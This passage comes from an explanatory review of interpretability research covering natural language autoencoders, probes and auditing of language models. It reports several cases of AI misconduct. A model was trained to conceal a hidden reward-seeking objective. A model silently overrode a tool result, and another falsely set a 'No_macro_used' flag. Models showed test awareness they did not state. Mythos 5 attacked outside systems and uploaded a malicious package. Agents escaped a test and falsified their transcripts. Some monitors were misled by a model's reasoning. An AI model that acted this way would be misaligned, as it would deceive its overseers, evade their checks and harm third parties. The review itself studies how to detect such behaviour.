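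They also replaced the LatentQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second half that the text of the first half wouldn't answer but its activations might. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracle still made things up frequently, and in many settings reading the model's written reasoning led to the same insight.

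### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The activation verbalizer V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, z. The reconstructor R sees only this text and has to turn it back into the activation. The better the text describes the activation, the easier this should be. The loss is the squared error,

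loss = average of |h − R(z)|²,

and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If the squared error averages 0.24 and the squared distance from h̄ averages 0.8, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts that break off at random points and summarises the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This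 typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. Each training step has four parts:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.
4. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

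The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through its choice of discrete words. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far. By the end of training, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 data-centre GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

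### Testing the descriptions

A high FVE shows that the text helps the reconstructor, but people might not understand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the descriptions contained information they expected to find in the activations, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. They ran five such tests on verbalizers for three Claude models. The scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little. On one test, the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

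These tests don't rule out text inversion. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do very well on all of them, and the descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word. The verbalizer can't copy everything, because the texts used in training are longer than its descriptions.

The two models might also develop a private code, in which paragraph order or odd word choices carry information that human readers miss. Rewriting the text should destroy such a code. The researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's ordinary meaning. But some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising, so the training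 objective alone does not keep the text readable. The quality of the writing declined even with the warm start.

To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, the researchers returned to the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation:

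h → h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|,

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were barely coherent.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push may simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a system message contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit changed only the part of the description about the reward. A random push of the same kind had less effect. However, the model's original behaviour was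 fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Confabulation

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, which researchers call confabulations. In one example, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims are like this one, wrong in detail but related to the subject.

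Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check individual claims from the descriptions against the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to any single detail.

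The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false claims, since a claim that doesn't match the activation shouldn't help to rebuild it. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the error grew. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims.

False claims can even help the reconstruction. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, and deleting false claims related to the subject harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. A description can therefore give a good reconstruction and still be wrong in its details. Consistent with this, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the FVE rose.

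All these checks concern claims about the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" is harder to check, because nobody can observe what the model suspects. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible suspicion that the activation doesn't contain. Unlike an oracle, though, it receives no question that could suggest an answer. Researchers have used verbalizers to audit new Claude models and have checked the results with other methods.

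### Contents without steps

Even an accurate description of an activation gives only its content, not the steps that produced it. On the Dallas prompt, a verbalizer's output might say that the model represents Texas at the last word, but it wouldn't identify the attention heads that brought that information there or the neurons that will use it to produce "Austin". It also doesn't show which part of the activation led to which claim. Nanda similarly says the J-lens reveals a model's variables but not its algorithms.

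There may be partial exceptions. When Nanda's team applied the J-lens to Qwen on ambiguous sentences, it often listed Chinese tokens for "what does this mean", followed in some cases by the genre of the text, such as "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. The team tentatively interprets this as the model representing the task it is about to carry out. Even so, the tokens would only name the task, and explaining how the model does it would still require a circuit.

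## Use in auditing large models

An auditor looks for faults that a model's developers may not know about. Explanations of the model's internals can suggest possible faults, confirm a suspicion that arose elsewhere, or help rule a fault out. Ruling a fault out is hardest, because finding nothing means little unless the tool would almost certainly have found the fault if it existed.

### A planted objective

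In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from its reward model, the network that grades answers during training, and asked teams who had not been told about this fault to find it. To create the fault, they first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate and answers lower if they advised people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why it did so.

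Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. The comparison doesn't show how much the autoencoders helped, because the successful teams could also search the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data.

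Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the test with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original study. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

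In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations across the reply. Some described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others. The descriptions helped the agent find the reason behind the habits, but did not help it find significantly more of them.

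Natural language autoencoders also raised the agent's success rate when it could search all the training data. They did not help when it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. In that case, the agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Agents with all the training data did worse than agents with only the pretraining data, because they expected the fault to come from later training and searched mainly the data from that stage.

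The conditions favoured the new tool in two ways. First, the verbalizer, the half of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the faulty model. Its weights therefore already contained knowledge of the invented paper, which it could have used instead of reading the information from the activations. This possibility makes the result weaker evidence about the activations, though an auditor may not care where a useful clue comes from. Second, the researchers chose a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick.

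The test supports using these descriptions to suggest hypotheses. Even under these conditions, agents without the training data failed to find the objective at least 85% of the time, so a report of no problems from one of them would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

### Russian replies and a wrong tool result

The same tool was used in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where nobody knew the answers in advance. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. On one such prompt, the tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

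They then examined five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This made them suspect that someone had translated some prompts in the training data into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

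Here the descriptions suggested the hypothesis, and the training data supported it. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more strictly whether they caused the behaviour. Someone who had read only the replies might also have thought to search the data for mismatched languages, but the descriptions pointed specifically to translated prompts.

In another case, automated behavioural tests had already found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that stored answer.

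An attribution graph supported this account. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its reply, it attended to the tool's answer, but more strongly to its own. The graph is good confirmation because it traces the number through the model, which a description can't do.

The graph does not settle whether the model meant to deceive the user. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, but it relies on deception not being mentioned at earlier tokens, and descriptions can leave things out.

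Sometimes the transcript already shows most of what matters. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called *No_macro_used* with the value "True", which anyone reading the code can see is false. The natural-language descriptions added a possible motive that the model had not written about, which was to mislead the grader.

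### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model can tell that it is in a safety test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. Some models write that they suspect a test. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined and mentioned no suspicion in its reasoning, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

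To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model grade the description at each one. If any of the 50 indicated awareness of a test, the whole transcript counted as aware. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. To check the measure, the researchers changed things that ought to affect the model's suspicions and looked at whether it moved in the expected direction:

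- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary traffic. The measure was higher on most of the evaluations.
- **Steering.** They added a vector to the model's activations that represents being tested, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. One chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

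In the first and third checks, the text itself differs, so the verbalizer might only be recognising what an exam question looks like. Steering avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same, but it adds the signal to the activations artificially. It therefore shows that the verbalizer can detect such a signal, but does not show that the model normally produces one. Together, the three checks make it likely that the measure tracks something real.

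On a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic reports signs that the model was aware of being tested 16% of the time, though it never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on conversations from Claude website users who had allowed training on their data. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, the measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

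The percentages do not say how strongly the model suspects a test. They also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

The definition of awareness also matters. The grader accepted, for example, the description "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model might recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that someone is testing it at that moment.

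The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than those statements did. It sampled only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, which may explain some of the misses, but even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention it. A low score therefore doesn't rule out awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might work too. They prefer descriptions to questions because a question prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

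### Investigating incidents

In 2026, laboratories also had to explain real incidents. Anthropic investigated four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

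Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as the model's real belief, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote. Anthropic's follow-up investigation used natural language autoencoders and the template lens, a tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The results "weakly" suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

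Simpler experiments produced clearer evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, investigators restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and made the signs of a real system more obvious. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment about as often as before. Adding a single unambiguous line saying that the host was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

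These experiments show how the model's behaviour depended on the evidence available to it, which a description of one activation can't show. But the edited transcripts only approximate the original situation. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with them. In this investigation, interpretability gave some support to a conclusion that rested mainly on other methods.

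A second investigation of Mythos 5 also revealed a lot without relying on the model's internals. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation, read the model's reasoning and questioned the model. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

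Written records are less dependable when a model has tried to change them. That same July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profit evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, with about 1,300 transcripts to work from. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found the agents had looked into ways of faking or deleting their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. METR could not rule out that it had missed more convincing falsifications.

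METR also could not run the main model involved, so it could not test the model's activations. Henry notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions interpretability. But the incident also supports using simpler tools, since OpenAI said that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### Monitoring models in use

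Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail without any tampering. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is part of his case for monitors that inspect activations directly.

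Cost limits which tools can do this. In May, Anthropic had called natural language autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. A probe is much cheaper. In its simplest form, it needs one direction d in the space of activations,

d = average activation on examples with the behaviour − average on examples without it,

and the score of a new activation h is the dot product d · h.

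Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses simple made-up coding examples to find a direction in a model's activations for reward hacking, or getting a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One was about computers designed to do well only on speed tests, and another about an AI system that cheated by hiding information in an image. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the written reasoning, and that the probes worked on data quite unlike the training examples.

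This is evidence for using probes, alongside monitors that read text, to detect a known problem. It does not show that a model is behaving well when the probe raises no alarm, and a probe can't be used to find a problem that nobody has thought of. The results also depend on how the problem is defined. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, but its examples of reward hacking include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory.

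## What happens as models and tasks grow

Auditors have found faults in Claude models without a full account of how those models compute. Whether anyone could produce a full account depends on how fast the work of explaining grows. People use "scaling" for four kinds of growth. A model can have more parameters, its inputs can become longer and messier, and researchers can try to explain more of its behaviours or explain each one more fully. A method that works for one kind of growth may not work for another.

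### More parameters

In 2023, most language-model circuits came from models no larger than GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) analysed by hand Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They chose multiple-choice questions because smaller versions of the model could not answer them properly. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, close to chance, but did slightly better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers. The largest version chose the right letter 68% of the time. The researchers studied only the last step, in which the model matches an answer it has already identified to its letter.

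One run of Chinchilla gives the direct contribution of every component to the logits of A, B, C and D. A component's net direct effect on a letter is its contribution to that letter minus its average contribution to all four. For example, a head that adds 2 to C and 1 to each of the others has a net effect on C of 2 − 1.25 = 0.75. Chinchilla has 5,200 components, with 64 heads and an MLP layer in each of its 80 layers. Of these, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

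The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it to the output. An earlier head, in layer 24, carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where it determines which letter the correct-letter heads attend to. The existing techniques therefore worked at this size, but the results were harder to interpret. Lieberum and colleagues found that the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched, and they had no satisfying explanation for this.

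They also tried to find out what information the correct-letter heads use. They could reduce the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without harming performance on ordinary questions. Tests with altered prompts suggested that the queries and keys represent a position in a list, such as "third item". But this only partly explained the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D, even though the options kept their positions. The heads may also use the letters themselves, which ordinary questions cannot reveal because C is always third.

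Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe the Chinchilla study as an intensive effort that took months. Much of the labour has since become cheaper:

| Work | Covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph by hand | one prompt | 1 to 2 hours |
| The same with GPT-5 mini | one prompt | 5 to 60 cents |
| Describing every MLP neuron | Llama 3.1 8B | $21,000 |
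| Training a cross-layer transcoder (estimate) | Gemma 2 2B | 210 GPU-hours |
| Training a cross-layer transcoder (estimate) | Gemma 2 9B | 3,800 GPU-hours |
| Training a natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | one layer of Gemma 3 27B | about 580 GPU-hours |

The estimated compute for training transcoders rises 18-fold for a model roughly four times as large, so it grows at about the square of the model's size. If that continued, training transcoders for a model ten times larger than Gemma 2 9B would take almost 400,000 GPU-hours. Two estimates are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that training dictionaries for frontier models could require substantial compute. Methods that work on a model's own neurons don't require this training.

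### Longer and messier inputs

Chinchilla read a short question and answered with one letter. The behaviours that now worry developers come from agents that write pages of reasoning and use tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post announcing the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, says that most existing techniques struggle in that setting. An attribution graph covers the choice of a single token. The model picks that token partly at random, then reads it back as input along with any results from its tools. A 5,000-token transcript therefore involves 5,000 linked computations, and a random choice or a tool result can change what follows at any of them.

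Natural language autoencoders can describe any point in such a transcript, but describing one layer at every point would produce 2.5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points per response to measure awareness of being tested, and a sample of that size would cover 1% of the transcript.

Explanations can fail on unfamiliar text even when it is short. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to have a clear theme. On a different dataset, other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most. testingthewaters proposes a demanding test of Goodfire's newer neuron descriptions on unfamiliar text. The model would read observations from a randomly generated process and predict the next one, so it would have to learn the pattern from the prompt. It is also unclear how far results from open models apply to commercial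 models whose architecture is secret.

### More behaviours

Each circuit covers one behaviour, and nobody knows how many behaviours a language model has. Automation helps researchers cover more of them. Annotating 1,000 attribution graphs by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, whereas GPT-5 mini could do it for $50 to $600. But Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

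Even 1,000 good graphs would not explain the model as a whole. Each graph takes its attention patterns and error terms from one prompt, so it does not predict how the model will handle other prompts. To generalise, researchers need to know which prompts the model handles in the same way, which is hard to guess. The mechanism for continuing repeated sequences stayed the same when researchers changed how common the tokens were, but rewording other tasks sometimes changed the mechanism. Researchers cannot check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

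A network's weights, like a program's code, are the same for every input, so reading them would avoid this problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why these are hard to read even for someone who already knows all the features. Take again the three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and suppose that later units read along the same directions. The connection from feature 1 to the unit that reads feature 2 is then

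d(1) · d(2) = −0.5.

A model's weights may suggest that one feature suppresses another. If the two never occur in the same text, this connection does nothing, and it exists only because the features have to share a small space. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had suspected that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku were interference weights, but had no further evidence.

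Turner and colleagues studied the problem directly by training a one-layer transformer and scoring its connections by how strongly they affect the output and whether they help or harm the model. They write that they could not previously point to specific interference weights in any trained transformer. Their work dates from August 2026, so research on reading a language model's weights as a whole is still at the stage of one-layer models, while explanations of single prompts already cover commercial models.

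### Fuller accounts of one behaviour

The 45 components in Chinchilla account for 80% of the positive direct effect, and the other 20% comes from many components with small effects. Typically, a few units explain most of a behaviour, and each further step towards completeness requires many more.

How many units a person would have to read depends on what the explanation is for. About 200 neurons determine whether Llama 3.1 8B writes "has" or "have" in simple sentences, and the traced circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. inneratom-ai needed about 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model to keep the whole prediction for one token nearly intact. At one minute per neuron, 257 neurons take a little over four hours to read and 286,000 take more than two years of full-time work, and the connections between neurons would take far longer.

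This problem gets worse as models grow, but more slowly than their parameter count. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of parameters increases 100-fold, the total number of neurons 36-fold, and the number of neurons needed per token about 20-fold.

### Showing that a mechanism is absent

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists with one convincing case, such as the experiment in which swapping Texas for California changed "Austin" to "Sacramento". Showing that no dangerous mechanism exists is harder, because the researcher has to rule out every part of the model, every combination of parts and every input.

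Samples help only a little. Let q be the share of prompts on which a harmful mechanism is active, and s the chance that the method reveals it when it is. The probability of finding nothing in n random prompts is

(1 − q·s)ⁿ.

If a perfect method (s = 1) finds nothing in 1,000 prompts, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any mechanism active on more than about 0.3% of prompts. A model that answers a million prompts a day could still misbehave on 3,000 of them. If the method reveals the mechanism only a quarter of the time, the limit rises to 1.2%. The calculation also holds only if future prompts resemble the sample. A backdoor breaks this condition, because its secret trigger may never appear in random text and yet work every time for someone who knows it.

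A complete account of the mechanisms was supposed to remove this dependence on samples. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help bound the range of a model's possible errors, which would open up uses where a few mistakes could do great harm. A bound is a claim about all inputs, so it needs evidence that covers more than samples. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says in a podcast interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's messiness to give robust guarantees. The measurements so far support his view. The best proofs about even a one-layer network that picks the largest of four numbers became much weaker as they became shorter.

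### Agents as researchers

If a full account is too long for people to write, AI agents might write it. They already do much of the routine work. *ADAG* automatically finds, groups and describes the neurons behind a behaviour. Tigges and colleagues had agents run experiments on neurons before describing them, and Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent choose neurons for detecting harmful text.

In *J-space, open models*, Elie delegated most of a study to Anthropic's Fable model. Elie discussed some initial ideas about the J-lens with the model and let it suggest more. The model then ran the experiments almost autonomously on a computing cluster and wrote the article. The six experiments cover, among other things, when the structure that the lens detects forms during training and whether it transfers between models. Elie says there would not have been time to do all this by hand.

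Elie also admits to not being an expert, and says the design of the experiments probably wouldn't make complete sense to someone who is. The article's numbers were all recomputed from the stored results, which guards against invented figures but not against an experiment that measures the wrong thing.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Cammarata describes a tool that counted some of the texts activating a *Titanic* neuron as unrelated to the neuron's main job. In many of these texts, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. An agent that relies on a tool like this can repeat the error for thousands of neurons. People also still decide what counts as success. There was no established standard for a good group of neurons, so *ADAG* chose three properties and built its measures around them.

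Making experiments easier to run also brings back the problem of uncorrected comparisons seen in the dead salmon study. An agent that tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold will find support for about 50 of them. Repeating the work with other agents is a sensible check, but the results may differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience project in which research groups reached different results from the same data and question.

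It is also uncertain whether an agent can explain a model more capable than itself. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. The main successes of automation barely test this claim, because in each case the explainer was at least as capable as the model it explained. GPT-4 explained GPT-2 XL, GPT-5 mini explained Gemma 2 2B, and verbalizers start as copies of the model they describe.

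### Full understanding or practical aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists obstacles that the team did not expect to disappear soon, including the reconstruction error of learned features, self-repair after ablations, and the cost of training models that are interpretable by design. The team now starts from a practical problem, chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

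Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* draws on an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in safety tests, apparently because it recognised them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research, did no better. Nanda concludes that the impact came from a very simple method and owed nothing to the pursuit of near-complete understanding.

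The team acknowledges that, in this example, it is hard to tell whether the model behaves differently because it no longer suspects a test or because the intervention disturbed something else. The method also requires researchers to know what they are looking for. When they don't, the team still considers sparse autoencoders useful.

Some critics think the practical turn gives up too much. One commenter on the DeepMind post argues that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that lack their overhead, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it leads to understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail on both counts. That goes too far, since they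 beat other tools in an auditing test, but nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim.

Anthropic's team announced a move away from full decomposition a year after DeepMind's team did. Lindsey emphasises urgency because models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. The incident investigations only partly support this argument, because simple experiments on the model's behaviour gave clearer answers than its activations did.

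Cammarata reaches the opposite conclusion about full understanding. He thinks researchers made the task look hopeless by misreading neurons, and that they can now study a network's own parts directly, with agents running the experiments. He trained versions of his improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly understandable. Small versions have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for particular kinds. He reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

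If this holds up, neurons need not become less readable as models grow, which removes one of the main reasons for pessimism. The number of neurons per token still grows, however, and the finding does not explain how those neurons work together. Cammarata says he mostly understands the image network, but nobody has made a comparable claim about a large language model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such an understanding is possible at all. They note that meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and they see no reason to expect that tracking every neuron would work better. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short explanation captured everything, a much simpler model could do the same job.

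This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model. A network trained on modular addition is an exception, but it is consistent with the argument because one line of code can replace the network. The argument is weaker against explaining a single behaviour, for which a few hundred neurons can be enough, or against a long explanation that people and agents search as they would a large codebase.

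They also argue that any summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The Chinchilla results with random letters support this argument. But circuits have sometimes helped researchers predict rare failures. For example, the bracket-counting circuit led them to predict correctly that the full model would fail on long nested lists.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model. The vector that changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour is a tool of this kind, so their advice is close to DeepMind's practice. But Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut funding for the remaining ambitious work and plan on the assumption that it will fail, while DeepMind's team regards it as one bet among several and would judge it by its results on practical tasks.
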